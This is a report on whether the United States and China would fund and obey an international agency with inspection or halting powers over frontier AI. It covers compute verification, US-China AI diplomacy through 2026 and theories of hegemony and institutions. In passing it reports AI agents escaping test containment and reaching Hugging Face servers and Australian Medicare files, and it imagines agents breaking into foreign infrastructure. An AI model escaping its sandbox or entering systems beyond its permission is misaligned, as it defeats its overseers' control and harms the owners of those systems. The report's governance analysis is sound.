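# Whether the United States and China would underwrite an AI agency that constrains them

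## What would the agency do, and what does underwriting it mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the programmes that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run such programmes in the United States, and DeepSeek is a well-known Chinese developer. These systems differ from other AI largely in their compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 10,000 times that of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier.

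Governments can also control compute more easily than a trained model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy. The chips behind the model are expensive, need electricity on the scale of a power station, and come from very few suppliers. Belfield counts only one to three companies in the world at many steps of the supply chain.

Most of those chips go to the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned an even smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. For training frontier models, Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the two countries account for nearly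 all the estimated compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

A rule that leaves out either country has a large gap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would take a couple of years if both countries paused. These are rough numbers from researchers who want a halt, but it is hard to dispute that catching up would take longer if both paused.

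No international body currently has authority over frontier AI programmes. Accascina (2026) points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that no shared system exists for evaluating training runs or reporting incidents across borders. In this report, "the agency" means a hypothetical international organisation with authority over frontier AI programmes, including American and Chinese ones. Whether Washington and Beijing would pay for it, protect it and obey it depends a good deal on what powers it would have over them.

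### Five grades of authority

An agency with the least authority would only publish assessments. The United Nations already has something like this in its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first global assessment in July 2026. That month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The panel could publish a similar finding about a DeepSeek model, such as how easily users can remove its safeguards, but neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek would have to act on the panel's findings.

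At the next level up, developers or their governments must send the agency incident reports. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident and the one in which an agent got into nonpublic files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which the Australian prime minister confirmed in September. DeepSeek would have to file a report if one of its agents escaped a test and got into a server in Singapore. The case for such reports is partly military. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the concern that a system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the affected country would struggle to tell whether the act was accidental or ordered. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency notification channel in September 2026, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine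 partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The agency's staff would inspect data centres in person. In the United States they might visit Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. In China they might visit Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. As Belfield describes it, much of the monitoring would be remote. An auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors on site would then pick chips or racks at random and check that no one has tampered with the monitoring.

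The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA makes routine visits and can request a special inspection when it lacks enough information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests what could trigger a special inspection for AI, including compute use that does not match the declared workload and credible reports from third parties. These are all forms of verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. According to Shih, Song and colleagues in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), verification lets countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them.

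With licensing, a developer needs permission before it starts a training run. It might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does. The effect of licensing depends mostly on the threshold. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so an agency with those rules would have had to refuse both. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, around which several national rules had converged by 2024, and neither model would have needed permission at that level.

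The agency's strongest power would be to order a halt. The US government used a similar power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says both were offline worldwide for 18 days. An agency with this power could have sent Anthropic the order itself, whether or not the White House agreed. It could also order DeepSeek to stop a training run halfway, and Beijing would be obliged to make sure DeepSeek complied.

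A halt works well on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but does little once the developer has published the model's weights (the trained parameters), because nobody can recall them. DeepSeek routinely publishes weights, so the agency would have to order a halt at a company like that before the model's release.

Inspection is the step that matters most to a sponsor. A government can host a scientific panel, and even file incident reports, without giving up control of its own programme. Once the agency has inspection or stronger powers, the government has to accept self-binding, meaning that the agency it pays for may inspect or limit what the government itself builds.

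### What a sponsor gives

Underwriting an institution means founding, funding, supplying, protecting and obeying it, to the point where it would fail if the sponsor withdrew. For an AI agency, this involves five contributions.

Money is probably the easiest part of underwriting the agency. An inspectorate would presumably cost little compared with the programmes it inspects, since Belfield expects single training runs to cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions.

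Technical access means that the agency can test models, enter data centres and have engineers explain what they are running. Some of this already happens, but only between governments and companies. The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the main laboratories.

The agency would also need intelligence, because a register of declared chips misses the undeclared ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so outsiders know the number only roughly. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, member states' intelligence services and police would find undeclared chips using supply-chain records, power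 consumption, whistleblowers and any other sources they have.

The sponsor also protects the agency politically. It presses states that refuse inspectors, votes for the agency's budget in other forums, and defends its director when a powerful member wants a more compliant one.

Underwriting the agency also means obeying its adverse rulings, which gives the sponsor less control than its other contributions do. A government can adjust the money, access, intelligence and protection it provides. It can cut the budget next year, and it chooses which sites to open and which satellite pictures to share. These contributions also mostly serve its interests, since they help the agency look into other countries' programmes. Obedience requires no sacrifice until the agency rules against the sponsor, which may then lose its lead in the technology by complying.

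Nobody can force a state that underwrites the agency to keep its commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of governance regimes, notes that the IAEA, by design, cannot compel a sovereign state. Its most intrusive inspections depend on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the most worrying states can decline.

One of Belfield's proposals is a joint frontier AI project in which American allies share the cost and contribute chips, talent and energy. He thinks it more likely that Washington would make the decisions and consult the others, because consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution all risk gridlock or an outvoted United States. Although Belfield is sympathetic to international control, he does not expect the main sponsor to accept being overruled, even in a development project among allies with no inspectors.

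### Three designs under one name

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the IAEA's safeguards the most often cited model for international AI governance. But people who ask for "an IAEA for AI" can mean quite different bodies.

Some want a body that binds everyone. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, the United States and China would lead a coalition and stop their own large training runs along with everybody else's. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

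Another design would bind everyone except its sponsors. The obvious parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and has its other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and China would similarly run an agency that inspects and licenses third parties, meaning other states, companies and criminals, while continuing their own AI programmes.

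The least demanding kind of agency would only provide information. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed a US-led organisation with China as a member and said that it could resemble the IAEA. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, he proposed building it by linking the American standards centre with AI safety institutes elsewhere. Those institutes depend on voluntary access, so linking them would produce shared tests and perhaps shared standards, but no right to enter American or Chinese data centres. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July 2026 with China's backing, looks similar. Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase* lists its areas of work as development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

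A government could therefore endorse "an IAEA for AI" in good faith and commit itself to almost nothing.

### An "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI"

Belfield's paper, which he finished in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, is useful here because it pulls apart two institutions that most proposals run together. (Its other two are domestic regulation and the allied project.)

His "IAEA for AI" is an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards, monitor compliance (through inspections where needed), and spread access to the technology and its benefits. It would grow slowly out of the existing safety institutes. Inspections would come last, and he calls them a long-term goal because the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model inspection agreement. National regulators would keep the power to approve and halt training runs, so the agency would reach only the inspection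 level on the scale of authority above.

The "NPT for AI" proposes a penalty for states that do not meet the agency's standards. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Stockpiling would not help much, because each generation of chips becomes outdated within a few years at most.

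| | International AI Agency ("IAEA for AI") | Secure Chips Agreement ("NPT for AI") |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Sets standards, monitors, inspects | Withholds advanced chips from non-compliant states |
| Needs | Access to companies and data centres | Cooperation of the few countries that make chips |
| Pressure on a violator | An adverse finding | Loss of the hardware for frontier training |

Although the penalty formally applies to any state, it would fall most lightly on the United States, which dominates chip design and already leads the export controls that Belfield wants to build on. Its allies have some leverage: Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips inside AI data centres. But East Asian allies rely on Washington for their defence. It is hard to picture Taiwan cutting off American companies because an inspector had found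 against them, so the scheme could quite easily end up sparing the United States, its chief sponsor.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely, given the general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then be a target of the regime rather than one of its underwriters.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys critics of the comparison with nuclear control. They point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the prominence of private companies, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Others object that software is intangible. Belfield answers that last objection well by pointing out that a frontier training run needs a vast and visible physical plant. He also concedes that his proposals would be much weaker if better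 algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made the plant less necessary. And a count of chips and operations shows how large a run was, which is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they measure the dangerous material itself.

### The test

Suppose the agency finds that a training run at Colossus 2 or Horinger has broken the rules, and orders it to stop. Would the government that hosts the site still make its next contribution to the agency's budget some months later?

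To count as underwriting the agency, a state must both pay for it and comply with a ruling it could not have blocked. A rich state can fund a body and ignore it, and a state with a veto over every finding could pay on time for decades without showing whether it would accept a limit on its own programme.

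## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

By the end of November 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to keep talking about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. American officials describe two other promises from the November summit in Shenzhen, one about military AI and one about "joint guardrails", but the Chinese account of that meeting contains neither. None of these promises limits what OpenAI or DeepSeek may build.

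### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI near Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed that their governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced AI, which committed them only to a meeting.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for one day in May 2024 and issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American technology restrictions and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

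The two presidents made the firmest commitment of these years in November 2024, when they met in Lima during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

The promise rules out letting software decide on a launch, but it was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to do so. It leaves open whether giving an officer two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation counts as human control. Neither side could check the other's compliance without looking inside its nuclear command systems, which either government would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak news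 report on the meeting, said it was unclear whether any further talks or measures would follow.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 with his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has since become the main American voice in these talks. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that they could hold talks because the United States was "in the lead".

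*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes the outcome as an agreement to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, which is more modest than the agreed procedures that "protocol" suggests. The former American officials in Chow's article favor the talks because they could help Washington learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably knows this too, so its delegates have a reason to say little.

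### Washington, September 2026

The new round began just before Xi's state visit in September, when Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade negotiations, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Diplomats and security officials handled the Geneva talks, but now the people who negotiate tariffs also negotiate about AI. These negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, but either government could easily suspend the AI talks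 in a trade dispute.

Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit, 24 September. He wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House a few hours later that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. An American official told the newspaper that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

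The White House published the results late the next evening. The two countries had set up a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would also establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI. China's State Council released its own version on 26 September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. They match almost word for word, apart from the name. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

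The Chinese readout of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan also quotes, goes somewhat further than the American fact sheet. It says that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. The fact sheet's passage on AI has no equivalent of either statement.

The channel is the most practical item in the September package, but neither government has explained how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital abroad would presumably qualify. It is much less clear that China would have to report the theft of a model's weights from DeepSeek, or that the United States would have to report an escape that an American laboratory contained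 within its own servers.

China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the same report, Trump rules out slowing down and says of sharing, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Bessent sounded more willing by 10 November. In a New York speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could be useful. For example, an American evaluator might describe a test that catches models trying to escape their sandbox, and Chinese developers could then run it themselves. But sharing a test is a much smaller step than letting the other side's evaluators run it on an unreleased model.

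### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Some early reports said Washington and Beijing had agreed on "minimum guardrails". The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, reports him saying that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions.

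Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. This is a real change from September, when he wanted to leave AI as it was, but he has only promised to agree on something later.

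Bessent described a more specific result the same day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later said no major military operation should begin without a human.

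Those are three different rules. The broadest would require a human to take part every time a drone's software picks a target, while under the narrowest a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

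VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military promise. Global Times (2026) carries the Chinese account of the talks, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi says the countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. He had said much the same in September.

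| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| September: next session | "By" November | "In" November |
| September: incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| September: human control of AI | Absent from the AI passage of the fact sheet | AI must stay under human control |
| November: guardrails | Trump says that the two countries will do some jointly | Absent |
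| November: military AI | Bessent says that humans must be involved | No separate military promise |
| November: general aim | Guard against misunderstanding (Bessent, before the summit) | More communication and coordination, with AI under human control |

The two governments clearly agree on the dialogue and the incident channel, because both put them in writing in nearly the same words. The military promise is less certain, because so far it appears only in an American official's summary of a private conversation, and Beijing could disown it without contradicting anything it has published. China may well accept it, though, given the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and Xi's repeated calls for human control.

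The next formal step was a session planned for 27 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that both sides had confirmed the date and had discussed the agenda and participants, again through the trade mechanism. Whether the session took place is unclear. Trump and Xi also planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent has called the year's run of meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). AsiaOne expected the Miami meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. The meeting gives the presidents another early chance to say what the AI guardrails are, though they will have to divide their time between AI and tariffs.

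### What each government says about a global body

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel only publishes assessments.

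Trump has held to this position while discussing guardrails with Xi. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". The two statements are consistent if guardrails mean an arrangement between two presidents, without the permanent staff and rulings that an agency would need.

China's position sounds far more favourable. In November 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide, according to Elbalad News' *الصين*. The same month, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement backing a UN role in governing military AI, according to Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. China also has its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence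 Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Since it opened in Shanghai, its membership has grown from 29 states to 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

Beijing supports global institutions for AI, but it has not supported one that could order DeepSeek to stop a training run. Fu also said that governments should protect every state's right to use technology peacefully, and should avoid stretching the idea of national security or putting up technological barriers, which is largely a complaint about American export controls. He did not offer to let UN inspectors into a Chinese data centre. China can also expect a good deal of support from developing countries in a UN forum where each state has one vote.

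Washington has also been gathering a group, Pax Silica, to secure AI supply chains. It has 26 signatories and excludes China. The Standard calls it a non-binding political declaration. Some states deal with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation. Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and agreed days later to hold a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance.

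Neither government wants to slow AI development. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". China's current five-year plan, as quoted by Lonergan, includes the instruction to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Xi's calls for human control are compatible with that goal, because they set no limit on how capable a Chinese model may become.

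### How far this gets towards an agency

The incident channel comes closest to a power that an agency might have, which is to require incident reports. But the two governments would report to each other rather than to an agency, and neither has published a list of what it must report. If Beijing kept quiet about a rogue DeepSeek agent, Washington could complain, but no independent staff would investigate.

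The planned exchange on model testing would be about as strong a measure as published assessments, or slightly weaker, because the results might stay private. The two countries have agreed to nothing that resembles inspection, licensing or an order to halt. Their promises on nuclear and military AI restrict what armed forces do with AI but not its development, so a government could keep both promises and still train any model it liked.

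Their agreements so far don't show whether either country would underwrite an AI agency that constrains it. Each has contributed only officials' time and a few sentences of text, and no one has the authority to rule against either of them.

### What confidence-building can do

Lonergan argues that critics and enthusiasts should judge these arrangements as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. She does not count them as arms control because they include no verification or enforcement.

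She does think such measures could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The two governments compete hard for military advantage from AI, but they also worry about what it could do in a crisis. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, for instance, China warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. A country can adopt these measures without giving up anything in the competition, which makes them much easier to agree on than limits on training.

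Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance, and one agreement from that period is quite similar to the proposed channel. In 1971, while both were still building missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Their task was simpler in one respect, because everyone knows what a nuclear detonation is.

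If an agent under test at an American laboratory broke into a power company's control system in Guangdong, and Chinese engineers traced the intrusion to an American address, their government would have to decide whether it was under attack. Washington could call within the hour to name the laboratory and describe the test, which would give Beijing another explanation to consider. But a real attacker would make the same call, so Washington would have to add something Beijing could check, such as the agent's logs, or a time when the laboratory would switch the agent off so that the engineers could watch the intrusion stop.

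Procedures of this kind need to be worked out in advance. The American and Chinese security experts cited by The Straits Times proposed nuclear-style safeguards for such cases. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that has long run a dialogue on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing, has also taken up the question. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a Brookings discussion in October on practical steps for the official talks.

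Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's own security as well as to international stability. That could make reporting harder, because an AI failure inside China might embarrass the Party, and officials may hesitate to tell Washington about it while they are still keeping it from the Chinese public.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined.

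## Why would a leading power pay for a body that binds it?

A leading power has good reasons to pay for an agency that limits everyone else. It usually has reason to accept limits itself only if it values its rival's restraint more than its own freedom to build AI. Political scientists have several explanations for why strong states create international bodies, but most assume one dominant state, and the agency would need support from two that distrust each other.

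### Kindleberger: the state with most to gain pays

MIT economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the Great Depression partly on a lack of leadership. He argued that Britain had turned away from leading the world economy to protect the pound and jobs at home, and that the United States also put its domestic interests first (Kirkus Reviews, 1973). A leader would have kept its market fairly open to goods that sellers were desperate to unload, lent abroad in bad times, and acted as lender of last resort, according to the Independent Institute's account of his book.

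Economic stability is a public good, so every country benefits whether or not it helps pay for it. Small and medium-sized countries are therefore tempted to leave the work to others. Only a hegemon, a state strong enough to set up international rules and bear much of their cost, has both the power and the motive to provide stability alone. *Hegemonic stability theory*, named after the school of thought that grew out of this argument, quotes Kindleberger's conclusion that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) listed better economic knowledge alongside American leadership as possible reasons why governments handled the years after 1945 better than those after 1918.

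With both the United States and China able to underwrite an AI agency, it may end up with no backer, as the world economy did between the wars. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, notes that later critics thought a stable world economy needed no hegemon, though she finds that they overstated their case. An AI inspectorate would cost so little that two states could probably split the bill.

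Kindleberger's hegemon mostly provides money and market access, though. Nobody inspects the lender of last resort or orders it to stop lending. His argument explains why Washington might fund an AI agency, but not why it would accept the agency's inspections and orders.

### Keohane: rules make bargains cheaper

The political scientist Robert Keohane argues in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that self-interested states want regimes, his term for standing rules and organisations, partly because they make agreements easier to reach. Regimes supply information and cut transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing the result.

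If Washington and Beijing negotiated limits on large training runs each year without an agency, they would have to settle every time what counts as one run, how to count the chips and whose figures to trust. An agency could settle most of this once and keep the records. According to *The demand for international regimes*, members who get good information from a regime have a reason to keep it even after the conditions that produced it, such as a hegemon's dominance, have gone.

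Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, recalls Keohane's view that the most powerful states create institutions for their own purposes and generally skew them. Keohane's example of cooperation that can hurt outsiders was OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. A joint American and Chinese agency could similarly hurt third parties.

Keohane's account in *After Hegemony* suits two rivals better than Kindleberger's, because it requires only a common interest and a shortage of information. But Keohane grants that a hegemon's leadership can help create order, and neither Washington nor Beijing would willingly follow the other, so they would still find it harder to get started. His account also explains why governments would accept inspection better than it explains why they would obey an agency's orders. A government that mainly wants to know what is running at Horinger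 could get much of what it needs from an agency that inspects and reports but cannot stop anything.

### Ikenberry: restraint makes an advantage last

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) comes closest to explaining why a leading power would limit itself. He studies the settlements after major wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of such a war suddenly has much more power than other states. It can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to build a lasting order.

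A lasting order needs the consent of weaker states, which fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. The leader therefore offers to accept some rules on how it uses its power if they commit themselves to an order that suits it. It gives up gains now for larger gains later. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election know that their losses are limited and temporary.

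His main case is the United States after 1945, which led the founding of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. He concedes that Washington tried to bind other states while staying as free as possible itself, but argues that the institutions inevitably set some limits on American power too.

Ikenberry argues that the trade works best when the gap in power is very wide and the members are democracies, because institutions hold better between democracies. China is not a democracy. The United States has a wide lead in compute, but no war has devastated its rival, and Chinese companies are probably only months behind. Ikenberry also points out that weaker states have a reason to wait for better terms if they expect the leader to decline, and China might well do so.

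His account of the end of the Cold War is more encouraging for rivals. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, an undemocratic state can believe in, and value, the limits on its rival. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book as a successful first step but doubts its main innovation, the idea that institutions bind.

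### Stone: the strongest member can get round the rules

Randall Stone (2011) offers a less flattering explanation, in which the strongest state accepts the rules because it can set them aside when it really needs to. He asks how the United States, with only 17% of the votes, controls the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

Votes, vetoes and committee seats give a member formal power, which decides most matters in ordinary times. A strong state also has informal power. It can go outside the normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of the organisation, and the staff tend to cooperate. Informal power rests on what Stone calls structural power, which comes from having attractive options outside the organisation that would hurt the other members if the state used them.

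A state with good alternatives to membership cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would hurt it badly. The weaker members therefore let it take temporary control when its interests are strongly affected, in exchange for more say over ordinary business than their power would otherwise give them. They have little reason to stay if the strong state interferes too often, but the strong state may leave if interfering becomes too difficult.

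Stone's *Controlling Institutions* gives examples of institutions failing because they accommodated a leading power too little or too much. The United States sidelined the UN Security Council when the council did not support American policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The IMF leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

An AI agency of this kind would follow its rules in most cases, but when inspectors threatened something Washington cared about, an official would call the director. An order to halt a training run at Colossus 2 would certainly prompt such a call. The agency's founders could make these calls less effective through their choice of who makes the decisions. In Stone's view, a powerful state can most easily pressure an executive with wide discretion, and least easily pressure judges, who must justify their decisions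 with legal reasoning.

When no single member dominates an organisation, Stone expects a few major players to share informal control and bargain over it. As more states become able to manipulate the organisation, deep cooperation requires more open and legalised rules. The European Union remained loosely integrated for years before its leading states accepted such rules in 1986 and 1991. Two rival sponsors would have to choose between a shallow agency in which each could influence the director informally and a stricter one in which neither could.

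### Mearsheimer's objection

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, doubts that institutions do much to restrain strong states. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) defends realism, the view that states compete for power because no higher authority can protect them and none can be certain of another's intentions. He argues that the strongest states create institutions to keep or increase their share of power, so an institution largely reflects the balance of power among its members. In his view, NATO was essentially an American tool for dealing with the Soviet threat.

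He sees two obstacles to cooperation. A state worries that the other side will gain more than it does and could turn the difference into military strength. It also fears cheating, which is especially dangerous with weapons because the military balance can shift quickly. Both worries apply to frontier AI, where a hidden training run could produce a better tool for breaking into military networks.

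Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed several arms control agreements. He thinks such deals are possible when they roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy concerns about cheating. He would presumably expect an agency backed by the United States and China to closely reflect the balance of AI power, and to weaken when that balance shifted.

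Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that governments commit a good deal of money and reputation to institutions, which would be odd if institutions hardly mattered. They also note that Mearsheimer forecast in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate once the Soviet threat had gone, but five years later the alliance was intact and preparing to expand. Ruggie (1995) adds that American policymakers had institutional goals of their own after the war and pursued them against realist opposition.

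The more useful part of Keohane and Martin's reply is about information. Realists say that states must plan for the worst because they cannot know what others intend. Planning for the worst is expensive, and better information lets a state do less of it. If Washington knew that no Chinese site was running a secret training project, it would have less reason to rush its own.

Keohane and Martin also argue that worries about who gains more vary widely. They cite Duncan Snidal, who found that such worries have little effect when the gains from cooperation are large or more than two states are involved. They concede that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests are completely opposed.

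Cooperation is hardest between two rivals whose interests conflict completely, and frontier AI, with its two leading states, is uncomfortably close to that case. But American and Chinese interests partly overlap, because neither government wants an escaped AI agent in its hospitals' computer systems or a criminal gang with a dangerous model. An agency could therefore benefit both, though each would watch closely what the other gained. NATO's survival is weak evidence that the two would cooperate, since its members are allies.

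### When self-binding is worth it

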